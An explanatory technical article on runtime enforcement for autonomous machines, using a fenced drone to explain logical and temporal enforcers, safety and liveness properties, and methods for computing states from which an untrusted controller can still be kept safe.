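# Logical and temporal enforcers: runtime safety monitors for untrusted controllers in autonomous systems

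## What runtime enforcement is and when it is needed

Runtime enforcement keeps a machine within safe limits while unverified software controls it. A small verified component between the software and the machine passes on acceptable commands, replaces unsafe ones, and supplies a command when none arrives in time. Engineers have built such components for drones, and researchers recommend similar ones for cars that run on learned software. Runtime enforcement is part of a wider practice called runtime assurance, in which engineers use monitors and verified fallbacks during operation to limit the effects of components they cannot verify.

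Suppose a drone must stay inside a fenced area of 100 m by 60 m. The fence is a rectangle of coordinates, so nothing physical stops the drone at the edge. The drone flies at up to 5 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so stopping from full speed takes 1 s and 2.5 m. Every 50 ms it receives a new velocity command, which gives a direction and a speed. The software choosing these commands might be a neural network that follows a person, or a planner that surveys a field. It is an untrusted controller because nobody has verified it, even if it usually flies the drone well.

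In each 50 ms control cycle, the software reads the drone's position and velocity, and the controller computes a command from them. A checking component compares the command with the fence and either passes it on or substitutes another. The flight controller, a separate computer that stabilises the drone, receives the result and adjusts the propellers. The software then waits for the cycle to end and starts again. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2019) describes this loop and adds a timeout. If no checked command has arrived by a fixed point in the cycle, the system sends a standard command instead. For the paper's simulated drone, which also received a command every 50 ms, the standard command was to hover, with a velocity vector of zero.

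The 50 ms is the period, the interval at which a control task repeats. The deadline is the time by which each repetition must deliver its output, here the end of the period. At full speed the drone travels 25 cm in one period, so it travels farther before a late output takes effect. Whether a task meets its deadline depends partly on its worst-case execution time, the most processor time one run of the code can need. It also depends on what else is running. A task that needs 10 ms of processor time may finish only after 30 ms because more urgent tasks have interrupted it. Engineers can calculate in advance whether a set of tasks will always finish in time, but the calculation relies on each task's worst-case execution time, and a single endless loop makes that figure wrong.

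### Why nobody simply verifies the controller

The alternative is to prove, before the drone takes off, that its software will keep it inside the fence. Such a proof would have to cover everything the controller's output depends on, including the operating system. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk counted about 32.4 million lines of actual code in a June 2026 development version of Linux. More than half of Linux is drivers, as Leemhuis reported in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. A drone would load only a few of them, so the proof would have to cover less code than the total, perhaps much less.

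This part of the case for enforcement has also weakened. In 2019 de Niz and colleagues called operating systems impractical to verify, except for small kernels. One such kernel, seL4, was the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its implementation, and Heiser (2026) reports that it now runs in safety-critical systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One per cent of the Linux code would still be almost fifty times the size of xv6, but the effort needed for verification may well keep falling.

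The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may output but does not guarantee that it will output anything, so a drone controller running on that kernel could still hang.

Learned components are the harder obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. In the competition, a tool might receive an image classifier, one image and a small threshold, and have to prove that no change to the image within the threshold alters the classifier's answer. This is much narrower than proving that a drone stays inside a fence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies severe problems of scale and specification for the large models now going into vehicles and drones. Faster tools may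 solve the problem of scale, but specification looks harder because nobody can write down the correct command for every possible camera image.

In practice, developers test their controllers. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers driving systems that learn every step from sensor data to planned path, and it found that most public evidence for their safety still comes from benchmark scores. It concluded that a practical system will probably need runtime mechanisms around the learned planner.

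The fence, by contrast, takes four numbers to write down. Engineers using enforcement therefore leave the controller unproved and check each command against a short requirement like this one, only for the drone's current state.

### Isolating untrusted code, or using it

Another possible approach is to use a verified hypervisor, a thin software layer below the operating system that prevents a crash or virus in the operating system from reaching protected code and devices. Engineers can put the critical functions on the protected side and everything untrusted on the other, which de Niz and colleagues call disjoint-trust computing. This works well for software that the drone can do without. If the learned component only labels video for the operator, the worst it can do from the untrusted side is mislabel the video.

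But isolation is impractical when the learned component flies the drone. If that component were cut off from the motors, the drone would need a verified pilot, and if anyone could build one good enough for the mission, there would be little reason to keep the learned one. The 2019 paper argues that isolation rules out an unverified learning algorithm as the driver of a car, and that driving is too complex for a verified replacement to be realistic. Its alternative, mixed-trust computing, lets the untrusted component do the critical job and surrounds its output with verified code. The component remains unverified, but engineers verify that none of its commands reaches the motors unchecked and that some safe command goes out in every period.

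*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that if the safety argument rests on the checking component, a team can replace the learned component without repeating the argument. This is useful for teams that retrain their models often. The paper also warns that the exact conditions under which this works have not been stated, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them.

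Enforcement is therefore useful when a controller is too complex to verify, but the safety requirement is simple and the machine has a simple action to fall back on. A controller small enough to verify outright does not need enforcement.

### One wrong command and one late command

A monitor observes a running system and reports when it breaks a rule. If the rule is that a machine must stay inside a fence, an alarm when it crosses does little to protect people on the other side. An enforcer can change or supply the action that the machine receives. *CIPS* (2026) makes the same distinction between runtime verification, which is traditionally passive, and runtime enforcement, which intervenes.

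A logical enforcer checks the value of each command and replaces an unsafe one. Suppose the drone is flying east at 5 m/s, 2.6 m from the eastern fence, and the controller's next command is to continue at full speed. The drone needs 2.5 m to stop. If it followed the command, 50 ms later it would still be inside the fence, but only 2.35 m away and unable to stop in time. The logical enforcer therefore has to replace the command with a braking command now, which in this idealised case stops the drone 10 cm from the fence.

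Suppose the drone is now 10 m from the fence, again flying east at 5 m/s. The last command was to fly east, which the logical enforcer correctly allowed at that distance. The controller then enters an endless loop and sends no new commands, so the logical enforcer has nothing to check. The flight controller keeps following the last vector it received. Two seconds later, after 40 missing commands, the drone crosses the fence, even though the controller never sent an unsafe command.

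A temporal enforcer covers this case by issuing a default action, a fixed safe action such as hovering or braking, when no checked command has arrived by a set time. Here it would send the hover command within the first missed period, and the drone would stop about 7 m short of the fence. A temporal enforcer is not enough by itself, because a controller that sends a bad command on time every 50 ms never sets off the timer. An intervention is any instance of either enforcer replacing or supplying a command.

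Smaller delays also cause harm. *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (De Niz, 2017) distinguishes software that runs slightly too long from software that runs far too long. A small overrun can delay other tasks on the same processor, so they act late and on old measurements. A large one also leaves the logical enforcer with no output to evaluate while inertia carries the machine towards an unsafe state.

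The checking code itself can cause the delay. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2018), De Niz, Andersson and Moreno flew a small Parrot drone indoors, inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for the unpredictable software, and a six-camera motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. Their logical enforcer ran on Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, and they never obtained a guaranteed worst-case execution time for it. When a check took too long, the temporal enforcer sent the hover command and the drone stayed inside the fence. The paper gives no count of flights or interventions, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability. It is still a good reason to treat the temporal enforcer as a precaution against slow checks as well as against the controller.

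### What "trusted" means

A trusted component here is one that engineers have verified and also protected from the unverified code around it. De Niz and colleagues require both in the 2019 paper, because a proof about a piece of code no longer guarantees its behavior once other software can alter that code or its data. For example, if the enforcer stores the position of the eastern fence as 100 m and a faulty write by the controller changes it to 1,000 m, the enforcer still works exactly as its designers proved it would, but it lets the drone fly past the real fence.

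Enforcers need protection from delay as well as from memory corruption. Engineers can stop the controller from overwriting the logical enforcer but not from delaying it, because the logical enforcer has nothing to check until the controller produces a command. The temporal enforcer doesn't need a command, so engineers can also protect it from delay, as the 2019 design does by running it inside the hypervisor.

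### Where the two terms come from

Both terms come from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, a research centre funded by the US government. Before that, in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture already used a verified controller to guard an unverified one. The institute's 2017 work dealt mainly with checking and replacing values. *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) describes the institute's experiments with two drones, in which one enforcer kept a drone inside a fence and another kept the two drones apart.

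De Niz's 2017 slides already mention a logical and a temporal enforcer. The 2018 paper defined them, introducing the temporal enforcer as a second form of enforcement and renaming the existing kind "logical" to avoid confusion. The mixed-trust framework followed in 2019, with the hypervisor to protect the enforcers and a method for calculating whether every task meets its deadline. The journal version, *Mixed-trust Computing* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), appeared in an ACM journal on cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical machines).

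### The order of the design work

Most of the design steps need a result from the step before. Designers first express the safety requirement in a form that a program can check, such as the coordinates of the fence. They then use the requirement and the physics of the machine to calculate the states from which it can still stay safe. For the drone, these are the combinations of position and velocity that leave room to brake. Those states determine which commands the logical enforcer may let through. They also restrict the choice of default action, which has to be safe in all of them because the temporal enforcer sends it without checking the current state.

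Once the designers know how long the default action takes to compute and send, they can set the timer that triggers it. Next they protect both enforcers from the software being checked. If the drone has to obey several requirements, such as staying inside a fence and keeping a minimum distance from other aircraft, they must also decide which takes priority when two conflict. Every step relies on measurements of position and speed, so the designers have to establish how far those can be wrong. Testing and certification come last, and after a failed test the designers may have to revisit the margins they calculated near the start.

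## Stating a safety requirement that can be enforced

An enforcer can act only on a requirement that a program can check while the machine is running. "The drone stays inside the fence" is close to such a requirement, but "the drone finishes its survey" is far from one. Most of the theory that explains the difference comes from computer security research on stopping programs from misusing files and networks. Parts of that theory fail when the program steers a moving machine.

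### Safety and liveness

A run of the drone is the sequence of states it passes through, one for each 50 ms period. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens in a run. Any violation can be seen after finitely many steps, and nothing the drone does later can undo it. For example, staying inside the fence is a safety property, and a drone that is outside at step 2,000 has violated it even if it is back inside at step 2,001.

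A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone returning to its base. However long the drone has been away, it might still return, so an observer can never point to a step at which it broke the requirement. Formally, every finite run can be extended to one that satisfies the liveness property. A run that violates a safety property, by contrast, has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to satisfy the property.

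A time limit can turn a liveness property into a safety property. If the drone has to return within 20 minutes, a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the 20 minutes are up. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about shared computers. The rule that nobody waits forever for a resource becomes a safety property once it sets a fixed maximum wait.

### Halting a program and editing its actions

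Schneider asked which requirements a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only intervene by halting the program before a bad step. He modelled such mechanisms as security automata, which have a set of states and a rule for moving between them at each step of the program. One of his examples enforces the policy that a program sends no messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the mechanism halts the program if it tries to send a message.

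Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. They observe only the run so far, so they have to stop it as soon as it becomes unacceptable, even if the next step would have made it acceptable again.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies enforcers that can suppress an action or insert one of their own, as well as halt the program. In its main example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes apples, the edit automaton holds that action back until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. A security automaton would have to decide whether to allow the taking before it could know whether the customer would pay.

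The paper uses two criteria for enforcers. An enforcer is sound if everything it lets through satisfies the requirement, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already satisfied it. An enforcer that makes the drone hover forever is sound for the fence requirement, but it is not transparent, and it would be useless.

Edit automata get most of their extra power from holding actions back. An automaton that can suppress all actions until the run so far is acceptable, and then release them, can enforce any property of runs that end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's 2005 paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extended the analysis to runs that never end. It showed that this technique can enforce essentially every safety property of such runs that a program can check, and some liveness properties.

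The advantage disappears if the enforcer has to let each acceptable action through before it sees the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that in this case edit automata can enforce only safety properties, unless something is known in advance about what the program will do. If a run is unacceptable so far but could still become acceptable, the enforcer has to change it immediately in case the program stops there. If the program then continues in a way that would have made the run acceptable, the enforcer has altered a run it should have left alone.

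Drone commands are of this stricter kind. If an enforcer delays a velocity command by two seconds while the drone is flying at full speed, the command takes effect 10 m farther on, where the result may be quite different. The 2005 paper lists such time-dependent actions among the limits of its method.

### Machines that cannot be paused

Halting the controller fails for a drone as well, because the flight controller would keep following the last command it received. If the enforcer cut the motors instead, a drone flying at 5 m/s at a height of 10 m would fall for about 1.4 s and land roughly 7 m farther on, ignoring air resistance, when it could have braked in 2.5 m. An enforcer for a physical machine therefore has to choose and check a stopping action as it would any other action.

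Schneider found a version of this problem in his own theory. The rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, but no mechanism can enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. Halting works if the limit counts program steps instead of seconds. Schneider still saw no impediment to using security automata in safety-critical systems. But there is one for the fence, because the drone's position, like the time, keeps changing after the program stops.

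*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), concludes that an enforcer for a learned controller cannot halt the environment, so it has to decide at once whether to pass on an action or replace it. The survey also warns that in much of the earlier work, the enforcer intervenes only when the run would start to violate the requirement, which may be too late.

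Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, designed enforcers for programs that react to their environment in an ongoing series of steps, or ticks. These enforcers may edit events but may not block, delay or drop them. They must satisfy soundness, transparency and instantaneity, which requires that after any number of ticks the enforcer has released exactly as many events as it has received. They must also satisfy causality, which fixes the order of work within a tick. The enforcer first checks the inputs from the environment and passes them to the program, then checks the program's outputs and releases them.

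These enforcers can also edit the inputs. That makes sense for a car's cruise control, where an enforcer could cancel the cruise signal when the driver is also braking. But changing a drone's position reading does not move the drone, so a fence enforcer should only observe the position and edit the command.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced under these conditions. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives an example in which the first tick is always acceptable, but every possible event in the second tick is a violation. Because the enforcer must output an event at each tick, it cannot prevent the violation. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues prove in the paper that a property is enforceable if and only if every non-violating state can reach an acceptable state in one or more ticks.

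The fence requirement fails this test once the model includes the drone's motion. A drone 10 cm from the eastern fence and flying east at 5 m/s is still inside, but no command can keep it there. Engineers therefore enforce a stricter requirement that allows only enforceable states, from which some action always keeps the drone safe. Any mechanism that enforces a stricter requirement also enforces the original one, as Schneider pointed out, but it may forbid harmless runs.

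### Requirements with time limits

The 2017 paper also handles timed requirements, using a pacemaker as its example. One rule requires a ventricular beat, natural or paced, within a fixed interval after each atrial beat. The automaton for this rule has a counter, which an atrial beat sets to zero and each tick increases by one. A ventricular beat returns the automaton to its starting state. If the counter passes the limit first, the automaton enters a violating state that it can never leave. The enforcer leaves the pacemaker's output unchanged until the last tick at which a pulse would still satisfy the rule. If no ventricular beat has occurred by then, the enforcer changes the output to a pulse.

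Counting ticks instead of measuring time introduces an error, but Pinisetty and colleagues show that this error is always smaller than the longest possible tick, so it is under 50 ms for the drone.

"The flight controller receives a command in every period" is a requirement of the same type, but a synchronous enforcer that uses the published algorithm cannot replace a temporal enforcer. In each tick, the algorithm calls the controller and then reads its output, so if the controller never returned, the enforcer would wait forever. The method assumes that each tick has a known maximum length, which an untrusted controller does not guarantee.

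### Events outside the enforcer's control

An enforcer can't always prevent the events it observes. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, by Renard, Falcone and colleagues, mentions an enforcer on an aircraft's spoilers, the devices that reduce lift. The enforcer can block a movement of the spoilers but can only observe the pilot's commands.

Uncontrollable events can make a requirement unenforceable. Suppose the requirement is that no event occurs in the first two seconds. An enforcer that controls every event can hold each one until the two seconds are over. But if an uncontrollable event arrives after one second, the enforcer cannot prevent the violation. Renard and colleagues therefore compute, for each state, whether the enforcer can still satisfy the requirement after every possible sequence of uncontrollable events.

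They also had to weaken transparency, because their enforcers hold back controllable events while letting uncontrollable ones through, which can change the order of events. The weaker condition, compliance, requires controllable events to keep their order among themselves and uncontrollable events to pass immediately. Delaying velocity commands is not useful, but a drone's enforcer has to anticipate uncontrollable events in the same way.

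If a gust can push the drone harder than its motors can push back, no enforcer can guarantee that the drone stays inside the fence. The requirement therefore has to state an assumption, such as a maximum wind speed, and the guarantee does not cover stronger winds.

### From the fence to a set of safe states

The sentence "the drone stays inside the fence" leaves several things open, including what "the drone" refers to. If it means the whole aircraft, the centre of a 50 cm wide drone has to stay at least 25 cm from every side. Treating the drone as a point keeps the arithmetic simple.

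Next comes the choice of state. Let x be the distance in metres from the western fence, y the distance from the southern fence, and vx and vy the speeds in those two directions. The safe states are then

S = {(x, y, vx, vy) : 0 ≤ x ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 60}.

The conditions don't mention the speeds, because a safe state only has to meet the requirement now. The state still includes them because the designers will need them to work out whether the drone can stop. Every state in a run must belong to S. This requirement is an invariant, a condition that a program can check on each state separately. A time limit is also an invariant if the state includes a counter, as in the pacemaker.

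"Stays" could mean at every instant, but the enforcer checks the drone's position only once per period, so the drone might leave and return between two readings. If it can accelerate by at most 5 m/s² in any direction, it could do this within 50 ms only if it crossed the line at 0.125 m/s or less, and it would get less than 2 mm outside. Sampling is harmless here, though it might not be for a faster machine or a longer period.

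The formula also has to express the intended requirement. S puts no limit on height, so a drone 500 m above the field satisfies it. Schneider describes the same difficulty with his rule about sending messages, which works only if the designers have identified every way the program can send one. He suggests deriving consequences from the formal version, or running it on test scenarios, and comparing the results with the informal requirement.

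### Finishing the mission

Some requirements cannot be handled this way because they compare runs. Whether a drone satisfies "nobody can work out from the flight path what the drone is looking for" depends on which paths it would have flown in other searches, and an enforcer observes only the current run.

"The drone finishes its survey" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property, but the enforcer would still need an action that satisfies it. Hovering keeps the drone inside the fence but does not complete the survey. To guarantee the survey, the enforcer would have to be able to complete it without the untrusted controller, which the drone relies on for that task.

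Designers can sometimes enforce a related condition on the current state. They can require that the drone's battery always holds enough charge for the flight back, instead of requiring that the drone eventually returns. If the base is in one corner of the area, the farthest point is about 117 m away, or 23 s at full speed, so the reserve has to cover that flight plus braking, landing and a margin for wind. This works only if the drone has a verified routine for flying home.

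*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that must pass checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and reach a goal on limited fuel. Before the car carries out a command, a monitor predicts the command's effects several steps ahead. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission infeasible, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

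The researchers injected faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times. The faulty planner finished 44% of its missions without a monitor and 73% with this one. It also finished 44% with a Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. This is good evidence that a car can drive safely and still fail at its task.

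Lengthening the prediction from one step to four raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and reduced fallback takeovers from about 17 to about 5 per run. Extending it to eight steps added almost nothing. On runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, with no clear trend as the prediction got longer.

This is not yet enforcement by the criterion of soundness, since 30 of the 108 monitored runs still failed. The fallback took over in all 30, and 24 of them violated ordinary driving safety. In 9 of the 30, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri attribute most of the remaining failures to the fallback controller, which often could not rescue the mission in dense traffic or on difficult checkpoint layouts.

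## Calculating the states from which safety can still be kept

In some states in the safe set S, the enforcer can no longer keep the drone inside the fence, for example when the drone is flying at the fence at full speed from 10 cm away. Designers therefore have to work out before the first flight which states in S still allow the enforcer to do so. For a drone that brakes instantly and in a straight line, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. A real drone has to tilt before it slows down, and it drifts in the wind, which makes the calculation much harder.

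### States, actions and transitions

De Niz and colleagues model the machine as a set of states, a set of actions and a transition relation. The relation gives the set R(s, a) of states the machine might be in one period after it receives action a in state s. This set can contain several states because wind or an imprecise motor can change the outcome. The machine performs some action in every period, even if it is only to stay put.

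The enforceable set C is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- every state in C is safe, so C ⊆ S
- for every state s in C there is an action a with R(s, a) ⊆ C.

The second condition must hold for every possible outcome, so an action that only usually leads back into C does not satisfy it. An action a is safe in state s if R(s, a) ⊆ C. If the drone starts in C and receives only safe actions, it is still in C after each period, so a safe action is available throughout the flight.

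In their 2018 paper, de Niz and colleagues defined enforceable states as those with an action leading to another enforceable state. Many sets fit that description, including the empty set and the set of states in which the drone hovers inside the fence. An enforcer that used the hovering states would never let the drone move. The 2019 paper removed the ambiguity by specifying the largest set, which always exists because the union of two sets that meet the conditions also meets them.

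Control engineers call the set of states from which safety can still be kept the viability kernel. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls the safe states outside this kernel inevitable collision states, and gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour.

### Removing lost states on a small grid

The definition of C refers to C itself, but a program can compute C by elimination. It starts with all safe states and removes every state where no action is certain to keep the system in the set. It repeats this on the smaller set until a round removes nothing.

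Suppose a drone flies straight toward the fence along a row of cells. Its distance from the fence is 0 to 6 cells, where 0 is the last cell inside, and its speed is 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the controller can lower the speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and the drone then moves at the new speed. The table gives the round in which the program removes each state.

| Speed | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
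|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | round 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |

At speed 3 and distance 1, even a braking drone moves two cells and crosses the fence, so the first round removes that state. At speed 3 and distance 2, braking takes the drone to speed 2 and distance 0. The drone is still inside the fence there, but the first round has already removed that state, so the second round removes the state at speed 3 and distance 2. A program that looked only one step ahead would not have removed it. The third round removes nothing, and 24 of the 28 states remain.

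The table also determines the safe actions. A drone at speed 3 needs 3 cells to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it uses another 3 cells, so keeping speed is safe only at distance 6. At distance 3, 4 or 5, it has to slow down immediately.

The elimination always ends on a finite grid but may not on an infinite one. Suppose a gust can push the drone one extra cell towards the fence in every step, and the drone cannot fly away from the fence. The first round removes every state at distance 0, and the second removes every state at distance 1. On the finite grid, no states are left after seven rounds, but on an endless row of cells the program would run forever. Real positions and speeds are continuous, and Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, report that the procedure usually does not finish for such systems.

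### The margin for the drone

The figures for the fenced drone come from no published source. They follow from the speed, braking rate and period assumed in the example.

Braking at 5 m/s² from speed v takes v²/10 metres. A drone flying straight at a fence is therefore in an enforceable state if it is at least v²/10 metres away, which is 2.5 m at full speed. If the controller commands it to continue at full speed, the drone travels 0.25 m before the enforcer can act again, so that command is safe only if the drone is at least 2.75 m away. Between 2.5 m and 2.75 m, the enforcer can still stop the drone before the fence, but only if it overrides the command immediately.

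The 2018 paper uses the same rule. Its enforcer acts when the drone's distance to a side is at most the farthest the drone can travel against the enforcer's correction plus the farthest it can travel in one period.

A margin of 2.75 m on every side leaves a rectangle of 94.5 m by 54.5 m, about 86% of the fenced area, where the controller can send any command. Doubling the speed to 10 m/s raises the braking distance to 10 m and the travel in one period to 0.5 m. The margin almost quadruples to 10.5 m, and only about 51% of the area stays freely usable.

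Braking distance also limits how fast a machine can go with a given sensor. Slides by de Niz (2022), *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, give a vehicle that brakes at 10 m/s² a top speed of 20 m/s with a lidar that detects obstacles at 20 m, and 10 m/s with a sonar that detects them at 5 m. These ranges equal the braking distances, so a real design would need a margin for the distance traveled during one period.

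A fixed margin has to be large enough for a fast drone, so it is larger than a slow one needs. At 2 m/s the drone needs only 0.4 m to stop. The worst command would make it accelerate for one period, leaving it 0.11 m closer to the fence and moving at 2.25 m/s. It would then need 0.51 m to stop, so a margin of about 0.61 m is enough and 97% of the area is usable at that speed. With a margin that varies with speed, the enforcer depends on an accurate speed reading as well as an accurate position. Designers also have to add distance for a missed command, and the amount depends on the temporal enforcer's timer.

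### Why the edge of the set is too late

A simple monitor might let the controller fly the drone until it reaches the edge of C, and only then brake. This would work if the monitor could react at any instant, but it reads the position only every 50 ms. At 2.6 m from the fence and 5 m/s, the drone is still in C, so the monitor does not brake. When it brakes at the next reading, the drone stops 15 cm outside the fence.

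Engineers often compensate with a hand-tuned margin. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) calculates the margin instead. The method expands the set of lost states to include every state from which the machine could enter that set within one control step, assuming the worst possible command and disturbance. The safe controller takes over as soon as the machine enters the expanded set. At full speed, the drone travels 0.25 m in one control step, so the set expands by that distance.

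Borquez simulated a small robot driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a main controller that ignored them. In the run shown in the paper, with a control step of 0.2 s, the robot hits an obstacle if the safe controller takes over only at the original edge, but misses it if the safe controller uses the enlarged set. The simulation assumes perfect measurements and an exact model of the robot.

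A weak point in the accompanying proof is its assumption that the robot stays out of the lost states once the safe controller takes over. The proof bases this on a result for controllers that react continuously, but the safe controller also updates only once per step. This doesn't matter for a drone that brakes in a straight line, because its command stays the same until it stops, but it could matter for a robot that has to keep steering.

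A logical enforcer that checks each action can be less strict than a monitor that checks only the state. If the drone is 2.6 m from the fence and the controller commands full braking, the enforcer can let that command through. The monitor has to take over anyway, because it must allow for the worst possible command.

### Wind and model error

Wind makes R(s, a) larger because each action has more possible outcomes. All of them have to be in C, so C becomes smaller. Adding outcomes to allow for an inaccurate model has the same effect.

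Suppose wind can push the drone towards the fence with an acceleration of up to 1 m/s². Braking then slows the drone by only 4 m/s², and stopping from 5 m/s takes 3.1 m instead of 2.5 m. If the flight controller holds the speed at 5 m/s until braking starts, the margin is about 3.4 m and 83% of the area stays freely usable. If the brakes might also be 20% weaker than the model predicts, only 3 m/s² of deceleration is left, the margin grows to 4.4 m and the usable share falls to 78%. If only 1 m/s² were left, the usable share would be 43%. These figures, too, are calculated from the example.

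The usable area shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, because the stopping distance is inversely proportional to the braking that remains.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with model error. Engineers can build a more detailed model, which takes a lot of work and is sometimes less accurate than the simple one. Or they can keep the simple model and add a bounded disturbance that covers the difference. A bound larger than necessary shrinks the region treated as safe, but the drone may be lost if the bound is too small.

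*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) requires that the machine remain in a state from which the fallback can recover, even if it moves in the worst possible way during the total delay. This delay includes the time the monitor needs to estimate the state.

The formula v²/10 stops working once the drone's tilt matters. A quadrotor's state has 12 numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed. A grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ states, far too many for elimination. Engineers therefore make the calculation possible by using methods that find only part of the enforceable set or rely on a less realistic model.

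### Lyapunov ellipsoids

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state near a target, such as hovering at a fixed point. The number is zero at the target and falls along every path the machine takes under a given backup controller. The slides *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) compare the function to a cone with the target at the bottom. Since the number never rises, a machine that starts below a certain level stays below it. If the function is quadratic, the states below a level form an ellipsoid, and designers look for the largest one that fits within the machine's limits.

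*Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2018) calculates a set of such states for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It limits the drone's horizontal position to 2 m either side of the hover point, its horizontal speed to 2 m/s and its tilt to 45 degrees. It then uses an optimisation program to find the largest ellipsoid of states within these limits that the drone never leaves under the backup controller.

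Romagnoli and colleagues wanted to protect the drone from attackers. The drone periodically reloads its software from a clean copy, but an attacker may control it until the reload finishes. They calculated how long the drone is guaranteed to stay within the ellipsoid, whatever permitted commands it receives. This time is 0.37 s if the drone starts in an inner ellipsoid one tenth as wide, and the reload takes 0.1 s of it. The result depends on trusted hardware that limits torque during this time to about 7% of its normal maximum for roll and pitch, and 1% for yaw. The same limits apply to the legitimate controller, so the drone manoeuvres much more slowly.

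The calculation assumes that the full state is known, that the backup controller never commands more than the motors can deliver, and that the drone behaves linearly, which is roughly true only near hovering. The equations do not include wind. Romagnoli and colleagues simulated the drone's nonlinear dynamics, but they warn that the controller may not work properly far from the hover point.

Ellipsoids also leave out many enforceable states. Hobbs and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. By area, their ellipse contains about three quarters of the enforceable states. The problem grows with the number of dimensions. An ellipsoid inside a 12-dimensional box can fill at most about 0.03% of it, although much of the rest lies in corners where several quantities are near their limits at once, and many of those states may not be enforceable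 anyway.

An ellipsoid 4 m wide would also cover very little of a 100 m field. In *Formal Methods of Assurance for CPS*, de Niz (2019) describes how the Software Engineering Institute addresses this by planning the mission as a chain of waypoints and putting a new ellipsoid around each. The drone has to pass safely from one ellipsoid to the next. A video on the institute's project page shows an enforcer designed with Lyapunov functions recovering a drone as it drops, but one video cannot show how often the recovery works.

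### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates where a machine can go. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, its most general form, works backwards from the failure states. It gives each state s a value V(s), the closest the machine comes to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. From states with V(s) ≤ 0, no controller can guarantee that the machine avoids failure.

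For a drone flying at speed v towards a fence d metres away, without wind, V is d − v²/10, the distance from the fence at which the drone would stop. At 2.6 m and 5 m/s, V is 0.1 m, which is the 10 cm that remained when the logical enforcer braked in time.

The method handles nonlinear motion, limited motors and disturbances together, and it doesn't force the set into a chosen shape. Its main limit is that each added state variable multiplies the number of grid points, and Borquez needed about 5.1 million points for a robot with only three variables. This calculation happens before the flight, however, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, notes that checking a state against the finished function takes little computation.

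Other tools avoid the grid by tracking a whole set of states as a geometric shape. A common choice is the zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides that a computer can store as a centre and a list of line segments. Hellwig and colleagues report that many of these methods scale polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas grid methods scale exponentially. The shapes usually include some states that the machine cannot reach, so the computed enforceable set is smaller than the true one.

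Designers can also avoid computing the full set in advance. In what Hobbs and colleagues call the implicit approach, the enforcer simulates the backup controller from the state that the proposed command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated machine stays safe and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as hovering inside the fence. For the fenced drone, that means simulating about one second of braking. Predictive safety filters are similar but search for a safe path instead of following a fixed manoeuvre.

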